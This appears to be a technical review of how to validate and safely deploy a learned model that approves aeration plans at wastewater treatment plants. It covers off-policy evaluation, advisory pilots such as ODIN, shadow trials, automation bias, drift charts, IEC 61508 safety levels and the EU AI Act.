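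Their estimate of the policy's advantage still has a fairly narrow confidence interval, from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where survival and death differ by 2. The interval can be this narrow because the estimate also uses a learned model of patient outcomes, which the interval treats as fixed. With so few effective patients, the recorded outcomes can do little to correct the model's errors. A treatment plant that used the same approach would mostly be checking one learned model against another.

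Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that effective sample size is only a rough guide to reliability and that researchers should move towards confidence intervals. The sepsis study suggests reporting both measures, because an interval that leaves out the model's uncertainty can look much too good.

#### Automatic controllers leave little overlap

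The method has an additional problem in treatment plants because most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same inputs. According to the process-engineering review, every past episode in which the new policy would have acted differently then gets a weight of zero, and old data stop being relevant when equipment wears or operations change. The review concludes that the method needs more work before process plants can use it robustly.

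The oxygen setpoint seems to vary little under Avedøre's automatic aeration control. Hansen and colleagues report a lower quartile of 0, a median of 1.0 and an upper quartile of 1.0. At most about a quarter of the readings can therefore lie between 0 and 1.0, the range that matters most to a plant trying to save electricity. Those readings help only if they occurred in situations like the one in question.

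The assumptions are also hard to satisfy together here. If the controller follows its formula exactly and the records include all its inputs, no hidden factor affects the choice of setpoint, but there is no overlap. Any remaining variation comes from manual overrides and special modes, which operators may have used for good reasons that were never recorded, such as a smell or a phone call from a factory.

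#### Creating the overlap on purpose

A plant can create the missing variation by choosing some setpoints at random, within safe limits, and recording the probability of each choice. This resembles the step tests engineers use to fit a model, but the aim is to evaluate policies, including ones designed later.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how to choose those probabilities. If the designers know nothing about the later policy or the likely outcomes, they should give every action the same chance. If they know both, each action's probability should be proportional to

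(probability under the new policy) × √(probability of the event being counted)

The gain can be large. In one simulation, 1,000 observations from a well-chosen scheme were as accurate as 100,000 from uniform random choice.

Their examples come from recommendation systems, where the counted event is a success, such as a user playing a song. At a treatment plant the event would often be a breach, so the formula would assign more trials to the riskier plans. If a new policy would use two plans equally often, with breach risks of 1% and 16%, the second should get 80% of the trials. No plant operator would agree to that, so operators would have to accept a less efficient design and a longer test. The theory also assumes that one choice doesn't affect the next, which is false in a treatment tank, where conditions depend on the last few hours.

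Avedøre has four parallel treatment lines, so engineers could randomise one and leave the others unchanged. But the lines share a blower station, so extra air for one may leave less for the rest. The engineers would have to check that the test wasn't changing the results in the other lines.

#### Smaller questions and wider answers

Without randomisation, operators can still evaluate a smaller change. *DOLCE* (2025) describes work that replaces the original policy with one that stays within past practice. In the example with 300 dry nights, operators could estimate the effect of using the low setpoint on 20% of nights instead of 10%. The low nights then get a weight of 2 and the others 0.89, and the effective sample size is 270, compared with 30 for using the low setpoint every night. Operators learn whether a small step looks safe, but not whether they could use the low setpoint every night.

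The other option is to report a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that similar actions have similar average outcomes and calculate upper and lower bounds on a policy's value. Suppose ammonium peaks average 3 milligrams per litre at a setpoint of 1.0, and engineers are confident that each change of 0.1 shifts the average by at most 0.5. The average peak must then lie between 2 and 4 at a setpoint of 0.8, and between 0.5 and 5.5 at 0.5. If the limit is 5, the average stays below it at 0.8, but the records can't show whether it does at 0.5.

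The figure of 0.5 per step has to come from knowledge of the process, such as a mechanistic model, because the records contain no data in the range where it matters. The bounds also apply to the average night, but a gate is used to screen a change on a particular night, and an average peak of 4 can include nights that reach 6.

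## Live advisory trials and the operator's part

Unlike a replay of stored records, a live trial includes forecasts made before anyone knows the weather and operators who decide whether to follow the advice. There appears to be no published live trial of CCSS-IX or a similar gate. The nearest evidence comes from American plants where software recommends settings and operators accept or reject them.

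### ODIN at four American plants

ODIN, later renamed Hybrid Optimizer, is the best documented of these systems. The engineering company Jacobs led its development in project 5121 of the Water Research Foundation, which funds research for utilities. *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin* (Johnson, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes pilots at four plants.

| Plant | What ODIN recommends | Aim |
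|---|---|---|
| Durham, Oregon | Alum dose | Use less alum while controlling phosphorus |
| Agua Nueva, Arizona | Oxygen setpoint, twice a day, and sludge wasting | Use less aeration energy |
| AlexRenew, Virginia | Flows into and out of a storage tank | Even out the nitrogen load |
| Tacoma North End, Washington | Alum and polymer doses | Use fewer chemicals |

The paper gives no results for Tacoma, and the Water Research Foundation's *Development of Hybrid Digital Twins for Predictive Nutrient Control* (2024) lists only three completed pilots.

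ODIN is built around a mechanistic model. A "soft sensor", a calculation that stands in for an instrument, infers how much pollution entered the plant in each 15-minute interval from the measured flow, air supply and oxygen level. A learned forecaster uses weather forecasts and river levels to project the inflow and its concentrations 24 hours ahead, and the mechanistic model predicts how the plant will respond. An optimiser then searches for the best settings using a fast learned emulator of the mechanistic model.

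ODIN is less exposed to confounding than a simulator fitted to plant records because its effect of air on ammonium comes from equations. But an optimiser chooses ODIN's recommendations, so they will tend to perform better in the model than in the plant.

ODIN has no direct control over any of the plants. At Durham, operators enter the recommended settings by hand at fixed times of day. Johnson and colleagues give cybersecurity as the reason, and add that manual entry builds trust because staff can accept or reject each recommendation.

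### Durham's 20% target

According to *Full-Scale Pilot Testing of a Digital Twin Controller* (Force, 2024), the Durham plant can treat about 91,000 cubic metres a day and has a strict seasonal limit on phosphorus. From May to September, its operators add alum, a metal salt that binds phosphorus, before the water reaches the bacteria. To pass the trial, the soft sensor and the forecaster had to stay consistently within a 20% error margin.

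| Phosphate estimate | Period | Mean absolute error (mg P/L) | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft sensor | January 2023 to February 2024 | 0.49 | 18.0% |
| Soft sensor, alum season only | May to September 2023 | 0.41 | 19.3% |
| 24-hour forecaster | From October 2023 | 0.91 | 22.2% |

The forecaster missed the target even on average. The soft sensor met it on average, but the target says "consistently". The soft sensor's percentage errors have a standard deviation of 18 points, about the same as their mean. If they follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, about a third exceed 20%.

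The forecaster's published errors also start in October, just after the alum season, so they do not cover the months when the forecast would have set the dose. All the figures come from rerunning the latest version of the models on stored data, with later information hidden, not from the advice operators received at the time. An earlier abstract on Access Water's page *Yang, Cheng*, which collects talks about ODIN, gives a lower error of 12.2% at Durham, but that figure is for phosphate loads (concentration multiplied by flow), so it is not directly comparable.

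A forecast error can grow in percentage terms when operators use the forecast to set a dose. Suppose the forecast is 4 milligrams per litre, the target is 2, and operators add enough alum to remove the difference. If the true level is 4.9, the forecast is about 18% too low, but the water will leave the clarifier at 2.9, 45% above the target. Bacteria downstream may remove some of the excess, so the plant would not necessarily breach its permit.

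### Faults at Agua Nueva and AlexRenew

At Agua Nueva, ODIN models one of four parallel bioreactors. That tank shares a sludge-wasting pump with a neighbour, so the software attributed half of the pump's flow to each. When staff took the neighbour out of service in autumn 2023, all the wasting came from the modelled tank, but the software still attributed only half of the flow to it. The model's sludge concentration rose well above the measured one during October and November.

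A support check might have missed this fault, because the halved wasting rate could still have looked ordinary. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a digital twin needs reliable information about which units are out of service, including units it does not model.

The mechanistic model also exposed a fault in the plant's measurements. The ammonia probe always read higher than the soft sensor because staff had calibrated it with test kits that gave high readings when sulfide was in the water. The probe and soft sensor agreed much better once the laboratory added a sulfide inhibitor. A simulator trained only on the probe's records would have learned to reproduce the biased values.

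The same project reported a good match between measured and simulated airflow at Agua Nueva, but this is weak evidence because the match results largely from the soft sensor adjusting its estimate of incoming ammonium until the two airflows agree. The comparison with laboratory samples of the incoming sewage is more informative.

At AlexRenew, the software forecast a large spike in flow on 26 January because the weather service had predicted heavy rain that never came. Two days later, the rain forecast was accurate, but the software underestimated the flow from an extreme storm. A plant needs to distinguish these errors because retraining the flow model could help with the second but not the first. Suspect flow readings on two other days also spoiled the next day's forecast.

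ODIN's recommendations at AlexRenew would have reduced the standard deviation of the nitrogen load by 21%, from 1,350 to 1,061 kilograms a day. The first figure comes from actual operation, and the second is a calculation that assumes staff had followed the advice. The calculation is fairly credible because a storage tank is much simpler to model than bacteria. The recommendation system had been running for only a month.

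*WRF 5121 Final Report Overview* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) still describes the assessment of benefits and costs as ongoing. A 2025 follow-up on Access Water's page applies the soft sensor to plant design, where it helped save $7.4 million in construction costs at a plant in Washington state, but it does not test operating advice.

### Savings, and what they compare

Jacobs also runs a separate advisory system called Intelligent O&M. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) reports 15 models at eight wastewater and drinking-water plants. Operators carried out 54% of all recommendations, saving an estimated $1.5 million.

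Their first model recommended aeration settings at a plant in Tucson, Arizona, from April 2022 to July 2024. Operators followed it 65% of the time, and power use fell by an estimated 15–20%. The plant may be Agua Nueva, also in Tucson, where the ODIN team reported an aeration saving of about 10% in 2023. *Utilizing Intelligent O&M to Harness Machine Learning* (Registe and Rickermann, 2024) describes Agua Nueva as "on track" for an energy saving of 10–30%. These estimates may partly count the same savings.

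The ODIN figure compares the plant with its own past operation, so it also reflects changes in load, temperature and equipment. Comparing days when operators followed the advice with days when they did not would also be misleading, because they may follow it mainly on easy days. A fairer trial would randomly choose which weeks use the advice.

The sales claims go further than any of this evidence. Jacobs' product page for *Hybrid Optimizer* advertises cuts of up to 30% in a plant's operating cost, and Sandino (2026) promises in *Leveraging AI/ML* that the system will pay for itself in less than five years. Aeration is only part of the operating cost, so even a 20% saving in aeration power would reduce the total by far less than 30%.

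Carollo Engineers (2026) report that blower energy fell 57% at the Pomona plant in California after an earlier project introduced machine-learning control of aeration. The project was also meant to remove nitrogen at very low oxygen levels, and the announcement does not separate the effect of the learned model from that of the process change.

### Automatic trials with a comparison tank

Two trials of automatic control, in which software directly changes the oxygen setpoint, provide better comparisons. Both measure the plant's response to a model's decisions, although neither tests an approval gate.

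At the Nansemond plant in Virginia, Sparks (2025), in *The X of Industrial Control, Data-Driven Modelling, and Digital Twins at WRRFs*, used a digital twin to control one tank while a parallel tank kept the standard controller. The formula for the setpoint comes from the Monod equation. In simplified form it is

oxygen setpoint = KO / (R − 1)

where R is the ammonium that the bacteria could remove with unlimited oxygen, divided by the ammonium they need to remove. With a KO of 0.4 milligrams per litre, an R of 1.5 gives a setpoint of 0.8, and an R of 1.2 gives 2.0. The direction of the response is therefore right by construction, but the size depends on a good estimate of the bacteria. If the true R is 1.2 and the model overestimates it by 10%, the setpoint will be 1.25 instead of 2.0.

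The mechanistic model alone had an average ammonium error of 1.94 milligrams per litre. Forecasting its error from recent behavior reduced this to 0.57, and a further correction for regular oscillations reduced it to 0.37. Ammonium differed from its setpoint by an average of 0.81 milligrams per litre in the tank with the standard controller. In the tank with the digital twin, the average difference was 0.55 at first and 0.20 after tuning, which included adding a correction based on measured ammonium.

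Sparks notes physical differences between the tanks, so some of the gap may come from the tanks rather than the controllers. Swapping the controllers halfway through would help settle this. In the trial, the model also could not keep one fixed set of parameters, so a digital twin approved at one date cannot stay approved indefinitely.

*From Step Tests to Soft Sensors*, a 2026 Virginia Tech dissertation, reports a similar gain at full scale. In its controlled comparison, adding a forecast of incoming ammonium to a feedback controller reduced the average deviation from 0.31 to 0.11 milligrams per litre. The dissertation also reports that step tests are often impractical for ammonium control because the load keeps changing. The study used them for faster loops such as airflow and tuned the ammonium controller with a simplified mechanistic model. This is a practical objection to relying on step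 tests for aeration plans, although randomised tests over many weeks can average out the changes in load.

Both controllers measure ammonium continuously and can correct a mistake within hours. A plan that a gate has approved for 33 hours lacks this protection unless someone watches the tank or the control system can stop the plan automatically.

### Monitoring for drift

Johnson and colleagues propose a control chart to show when ODIN's soft sensor has become unreliable. The chart tracks a t-score, which scales the difference between modelled and measured values by its normal variation. A score outside the 95% limits triggers a warning and an investigation. A score outside the 99% limits triggers an alarm, and nobody may then use the soft sensor's value.

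The chart was run on stored data from Durham, not live. In 2023, it would have given warnings in February and November and alarms in October and November. The alarms would have come just after the alum season, when ODIN had stopped using an extra calibration routine, but the paper does not say whether this was the cause.

If staff check a healthy model once a day, chance alone will put about 18 scores a year outside the 95% limits and about four outside the 99% limits. The chart can also be slow to show a small, lasting change. If the average error shifts by one standard deviation, each check has a 6% chance of raising an alarm, so the first alarm comes after 17 days on average.

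A cumulative-sum chart handles this better because it adds up deviations in the same direction. If z(t) is today's scaled error, the running total is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

A second total tracks errors in the other direction, and the chart raises an alarm when either total passes 5. With independent, normally distributed errors, it gives a false alarm about once in 465 days and detects the same shift in about ten days.

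The limits also need a sound baseline. Johnson and colleagues used the whole data set to calculate the prediction intervals for a related plot, so periods of poor performance widened the intervals. For live use, they plan to compare new data with data from a period of acceptable performance.

*Implementation of Digital Water at HRSD* (Bott, 2026) describes a broader set of alarms at the utility that owns Nansemond, covering drift, poor model performance, excessive noise and sensors that stick at one value. The outage test of CCSS-RS did not cover drifting or stuck sensors.

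All these charts rely on plans that operators carried out, so a reversed oxygen response could persist for years without an alarm. A healthy chart is necessary for using the gate, but it is not a reason to trust the gate with unusual plans.

### Running a live shadow trial

Carollo Engineers is starting a 24-month trial of learned models that set chemical doses for disinfection at a water reclamation plant. The project will first validate the system in shadow mode, then let it control the doses automatically under an operator's supervision. The company projects savings of $80,000 a year, but there are no results yet.

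Disinfection suits a live advisory trial because its outcome appears quickly and is easy to measure. California requires the disinfectant concentration multiplied by the contact time to be at least 450 milligram-minutes per litre, and a concentration of 5 milligrams per litre reaches that in 90 minutes. The outcome of an aeration plan may take more than a day to appear.

For a gate like CCSS-IX, a live shadow trial could work as follows:

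1. Before a plan starts, the software stores the plan, the inflow forecast, the predicted peaks, the verdict and the model version. It also stores which tanks and sensors are in service.
2. The operator decides without seeing the verdict, and records the decision and the reason for it.
3. The software logs what the plant actually did, including any changes that the operator made partway, and then the outcome.
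4. Engineers regularly review every case in which the operator and the gate disagreed, along with a random sample of the cases in which they agreed.
5. The plant compares the results with criteria for promotion and rollback that it fixed before the trial.
6. After retraining or a major change to the plant, the gate returns to shadow mode until it passes a new check.

In shadow mode, operators can carry out a plan that the gate would have refused, and the result shows whether the refusal was needless. The plant loses this evidence once the gate can block plans. When the gate approves a plan that the operator rejects, there is no outcome to check, so engineers have to judge the case with a mechanistic model.

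Outcomes can also be misleading when operators intervene. If ammonium starts to rise and the operator restores the old setpoint after two hours, the log will show a plan that stayed within the limit. The plant should count an approved plan as a failure if the operator had to stop it for safety reasons.

A shadow trial measures the gate together with the operators' judgement. Suppose the gate approves 1,000 plans, of which 30 are unsafe, and operators reject 20 of the unsafe ones before they start. The log will contain ten failures in 980 plans, or about 1%. If the plant then drops the operators' review because the record looks good, the failure rate will rise to 3%.

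Simethy and colleagues describe an operator who compares two aeration plans before the next shift. If the operator considers both acceptable, choosing between them at random would gradually show whether the model ranks such plans correctly.

### How many approvals are enough?

By the 3/n rule, showing that the unsafe rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent approvals without a failure. The exact number at 95% confidence comes from

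0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299

The plan has to allow for failures in advance. With one failure the plant needs 473 approvals, and with two it needs 628. A plant that restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 299 approvals in a row without a failure, even if the gate is unsafe.

Even a gate that meets the 1% limit can easily fail this test.

| True unsafe rate | Chance of 299 approvals without a failure |
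|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1.0% | 5% |

The trial may also take a long time. At one approval a day, getting 299 approvals takes about ten months. In the Avedøre replay by Simethy and colleagues, the gate with both checks approved at most 23 of 64 plans. At that rate, the plant would need at least 832 proposals, which would take more than two years at one proposal a day. Overlapping plans add less information. If operators submit three plans a day and the outcomes within a day have a correlation of 0.5, the plant needs twice as many approvals.

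The result applies only to the kinds of plans and conditions tested in the trial, so a plant could reasonably promote the gate for small setpoint changes in dry weather and keep it in shadow mode for everything else.

Rollback criteria should work with much less data, because waiting for firm proof of a problem means accepting more failures. One possible rule is to return to shadow mode after two unsafe approvals in any fixed block of 50. A block has a 9% chance of triggering this rule if the true rate is 1%, and a 72% chance if the rate has risen to 5%. A single serious failure should also stop the gate until engineers understand the failure.

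#### When the model changes during the trial

Johnson and colleagues retrained Durham's forecaster every three months, using the previous three months of results. Frequent retraining helps a model follow the seasons, but it makes evidence about the model's approvals harder to collect. At one approval a day, each version would have only about 90 approvals before it was replaced. Even if none of them failed, they would only show that the unsafe rate is below 3.3%.

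The plant can freeze the model for the whole trial, but the model may become outdated. Alternatively, the plant can treat regular retraining as part of the system under test and pool the approvals from all versions. The pooled approvals give evidence about the average version, but one bad version could still go unnoticed, as the differences between training seeds in CCSS-IX suggest.

Running the old and new versions side by side would reduce this risk. The plant keeps relying on the old version while engineers compare both versions' results on live plans, stored plans and a fixed set of dangerous plans from a simulated plant. If the new version approves a plan that the old one refused, an engineer should find out why before the plant switches versions. Engineers should also run this check after some plant changes, such as the corrected ammonia calibration at Agua Nueva, which changed the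 readings even though the water was the same.

### Do operators catch bad advice?

Developers often present the operator as the main safeguard. *O&M Centered AI Digital Support Tools* reports that operators using the Jacobs tools keep full authority to accept or reject suggestions. This authority only helps if operators can recognise a bad suggestion, and the published acceptance rates do not measure that ability.

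The 54% acceptance rate at the eight plants does not show whether operators caught unsafe recommendations, and the abstract does not report how often the rejected advice was bad. If 5% of the recommendations were unsafe, operators could have reached 54% by rejecting all of the unsafe ones and accepting 57% of the safe ones, or by accepting all of the unsafe ones and 52% of the safe ones. In the second case, 9% of the accepted recommendations would have been unsafe.

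Controlled studies in other fields give reason for concern. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

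Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. People also monitored automation less carefully when other tasks competed for their attention, as they normally do for an operator on a busy shift.

Explanations may not help either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Those tasks are very different from running a treatment plant, but a plant should test whether witness explanations improve decisions before counting them as a safeguard.

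The effect on safety depends on both the gate and the operator. Suppose operators working alone catch 80% of unsafe plans, the gate blocks every plan it refuses, and the gate's errors are independent of the operators'. The table shows the share of unsafe plans that go ahead.

| Operator's behavior | Gate misses 20% of unsafe plans | Gate misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, operator reviews alone | 20% | 20% |
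| Reviews approved plans as carefully as before | 4% | 10% |
| Catches only 30% after seeing an approval | 14% | 35% |
| Accepts every approval | 20% | 50% |

A weak gate can therefore make the plant less safe than it was without one, even though the gate can only block plans. A miss rate near 50% is realistic for difficult plans, judging by the BSM2 tests of CCSS-IX.

A plant can use a training simulator, where mistakes do no harm, to measure whether seeing the gate's verdict makes operators miss more unsafe plans. Operators would review safe and unsafe plans, with the verdict shown for a random half. Some unsafe plans would carry a false approval. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 unsafe plans in each group, and more if a few operators review many plans each. The test should include night shifts and competing alarms, because operators would be more careful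 in a quiet classroom than they are at work.

It may also help to have operators record their own decision before they see the verdict, as in the shadow trial. This takes more time, but it preserves an independent judgement and shows how often the verdict changes it. Developers should not treat a high acceptance rate as a goal in itself, since the rate also rises when operators are persuaded to accept bad advice.

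Some utilities hope to reduce the operator's part. Bott's slides include a goal of eliminating shift work for plant operators and a proposal to use AI cameras to watch critical equipment while plants are unattended. If an advisory trial succeeds because an operator stops bad plans, its results will not apply to the same software running unattended at night.

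## Safety standards, law and the case for letting a model gate control

Engineers in the chemical and energy industries have long had to show that a protective device works before a plant relies on it. They do this using functional safety methods, which cover equipment that must work correctly to keep a risk acceptable. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. European AI law and official guidance on control systems add further conditions.

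### Independent layers of protection

Engineers begin by identifying the hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen with more flow, less flow, no flow or flow in the wrong direction. If a model screens aeration changes, the team should also ask what would happen if an operator applied an approval to the wrong tank, or carried out an approved plan hours later, after the inflow forecast had changed.

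The engineers then estimate how often each hazard would cause harm without protection, decide how far that rate has to fall, and divide the reduction among separate layers of protection. These might be a hard limit on the setpoint, an alarm that prompts an operator to act, and an automatic shutdown. If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. When an automatic safety function has to provide a large part of the reduction, the engineers assign it a safety integrity level (SIL).

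| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

A plant need not assign a SIL to an aeration gate, but the scale is useful for judging the CCSS-IX test results. SIL 1 starts at a risk reduction factor of 10. On BSM2, the segment check caught 93 of 187 unsafe approvals, a factor of about 2. In the Avedøre replay, the two checks together let through three of 17 unsafe plans, a factor of about 6 if those 17 were the only unsafe plans in the test, but they also refused most plans. Engineers would have to test a gate on 29 unsafe plans, and it would have to catch all of them, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%.

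Even that would not be enough for a gate that often has to stop unsafe plans. The table applies only to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. For functions it needs more often, the standard limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures, and SIL 1 allows roughly one failure every 11 years. If operators submitted 30 unsafe plans a year, the gate could miss only about 0.3% of them. IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction a plant can claim for an ordinary control system to a factor of 10, unless engineers build the system to the standard's requirements for safety systems.

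A later layer can make up for some of a gate's misses. If the gate misses half of those 30 plans, 15 will start. If an alarm that automatically restores the air then stops nine out of ten breaches, the expected number would fall to 1.5 a year.

Multiplying probabilities is also valid only if failures are random. A model that predicts the response to oxygen in reverse has a systematic failure, which has a fixed cause and persists until someone changes the design. Installing a second copy of the model does not help, because both copies will approve the same bad plan.

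### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor

The main document on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

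The report's example classification has two parts. The usage level describes the role of the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Runs inside the safety system, with (A1) or without (A2) automated decisions |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because of sufficient separation |

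The technology class describes how well engineers can verify the AI. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep-learning models probably fall into Class II or III.

A gate whose approval is the plant's only protection would be at level A1. If separate limits and alarms protect the plant, the gate would fit level C. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the plant calls on its safety system. A weak gate would then cause more alarms and automatic interventions, but not necessarily more harm. Class III technology has no accepted route to approval even at level C, so the plant would still need methods to verify the model, or enough separation to reach level D.

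At levels A to C, the classification allows a model to learn only during development. This conflicts with methods that keep adjusting a gate's threshold as outcomes arrive, which Simethy and colleagues list as future work. They cite the report to support explainable approvals but do not assign CCSS-IX a level or a class. Readable equations may help engineers argue for Class II, but someone still has to specify which properties the equations must have and test for them.

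A successor, the multi-part technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is being developed but does not appear to have been published. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 will turn the report's topics into requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

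### Hard limits, interlocks and a fallback controller

A hard limit on the oxygen setpoint takes one line of logic in the plant's controller, and an engineer can test it completely in an afternoon. It works the same way in a storm, after the model is retrained, or when the model's computer is down. An interlock is equally simple. For example, the controller can restore the air if ammonium passes a fixed value. Neither can evaluate a particular plan, but both limit the damage when the model is wrong. If a learned gate replaced them, the plant would lose its best-understood protection and its operator would have to prove that the model is reliable.

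The fallback controller can be the plant's ordinary oxygen control at a setpoint known to work. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes how a simple, well-tested controller can take over from a complex one before the system leaves the region where the simple one can still recover it. The fallback can recover a treatment tank after a brief cut in aeration but not after a slow loss of nitrifying bacteria, so it does not protect against repeated small cuts unless another rule limits their total.

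In many machines, blocking a command is usually safe because nothing moves. A treatment plant cannot stop, because sewage keeps arriving, so blocking an increase in air can do harm. The gate should therefore not be able to block such an increase, and operators should be able to restore the old setpoint without the gate's approval.

### The EU AI Act and the supply of water

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used to manage and operate critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documentation, and design for human oversight.

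The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many treatment plants are municipal, so the 2030 deadline may matter more to them than the exemption.

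The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count the collection, treatment and disposal of waste water as "supply of water" where this is an essential part of the operator's business. They limit the rule to operators that a member state has designated as critical entities under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one plant and not at another.

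It is less clear whether an aeration gate is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under the Commission's narrower draft, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

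Neither definition mentions the environment, but IEC 61508 counts environmental damage as harm. An ammonium spike that kills fish, or a burst of nitrous oxide, could therefore count as a hazard under IEC 61508 without making the gate high-risk under the Act.

| Use at a designated plant | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Advice on aeration, with independent limits and alarms | Not high-risk |
| Approval of aeration changes without review, with the same backups | Probably not high-risk |
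| Approval of disinfectant doses where people could drink or swim in the water, without a backup | Probably high-risk |

The Commission's examples leave room for dispute about what the rule covers. Its help page *Critical Infrastructure* includes tools that detect anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, and tools that predict sewer overflows that affect drinking water. It excludes a tool that warns electricity-grid operators of likely outages, because that tool is only one precaution among several.

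Calling a gate "advisory" may not exempt it either. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but under the draft guidelines a specific recommendation is more than preparation. If an aeration gate counted as a safety component, a recommendation such as "accept this plan" would not qualify for that exemption, even if an operator made the final choice.

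The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The Commission's help page still listed them as a draft in September, and no final version appears to have been published since. Even if the gate were high-risk, the Act would not require an outside body to check the evidence, because biometric systems are the only listed use that can need such a check. Compliance would therefore improve the plant's documentation without providing independent proof that the gate works.

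### Official guidance on AI in control systems

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies give four principles: understand the risks of AI and train staff in them, check that a particular use justifies those risks, set up governance and continuous testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also warn that staff may lose skills as they come to depend on AI, and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The advice on language models does not directly cover a numerical simulator such as CCSS-IX, but the warnings about drift and oversight apply to it.

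The guidance is voluntary, as are the relevant documents from the US standards institute NIST. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage AI risks. Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) recommends dividing networks into zones and controlling the traffic between them. *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (EPA and CISA, 2024) urges utilities to take operator screens off the public internet or protect them. None of these documents specifies how many unsafe plans a learned gate may approve, so each plant has to set and defend its own figure.

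### Sensors that mislead the model and its checks

A drifting sensor can defeat several layers at once. Suppose an ammonium probe reads 20% low and the limit is 5 milligrams per litre. The simulator starts from too low a value, the reading passes the support check because it looks ordinary, and the segment check compares four rollouts that all start from the same wrong history. If the true level later reaches 6, the probe reads 4.8 and the log records the approval as safe. The fault therefore also corrupts the evidence the plant would use to judge the gate.

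Safety layers should not share a probe. If the gate misses 20% of unsafe plans and an ammonium alarm independently misses 10% of the resulting breaches, 2% of unsafe plans get past both. That figure rises to 6.9% if both layers rely on one probe that reads low 5% of the time and they miss every breach when it does. Nearly three quarters of those failures come from the probe, so a second measurement would help much more than a better model.

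Errors in the oxygen probe directly affect the process. If the probe reads 0.5 milligrams per litre too high, a controller that appears to hold 1.3 actually holds 0.8. With a KO of 0.4, nitrification runs 13% slower than planned.

A plant that uses the middle reading of three probes can tolerate one faulty probe. This offers little protection if staff calibrate all three with the same faulty kit, as the sulfide problem at Agua Nueva illustrates. Laboratory samples and estimates from airflow are more independent. Johnson and colleagues suggest using ODIN's soft sensor to check a physical probe, or even to correct or replace it temporarily. But ODIN also adjusts its model to match sensor or laboratory data. A soft sensor tuned to a drifting probe will drift with it, so a plant that uses it as a check should tune it to laboratory samples.

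ODIN also cleans incoming data and fills gaps before the data reach the model. A gate should receive a flag for every filled value and should reject a plan when too many recent readings are estimates. One aim of the Durham pilot is to assess how long it takes to discover erroneous data. Measuring this delay would be useful for a gate too, because every approval between the start of a fault and its discovery is suspect.

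#### Tampering and mistakes

Deliberate interference can look like an ordinary fault. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes an attack on the sewerage control system at Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. A man who had worked for the contractor that installed the system interfered with its pumping stations and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. Some pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Staff first looked for technical faults. A model that relied on the central computer's data would have had the same incomplete information as the staff.

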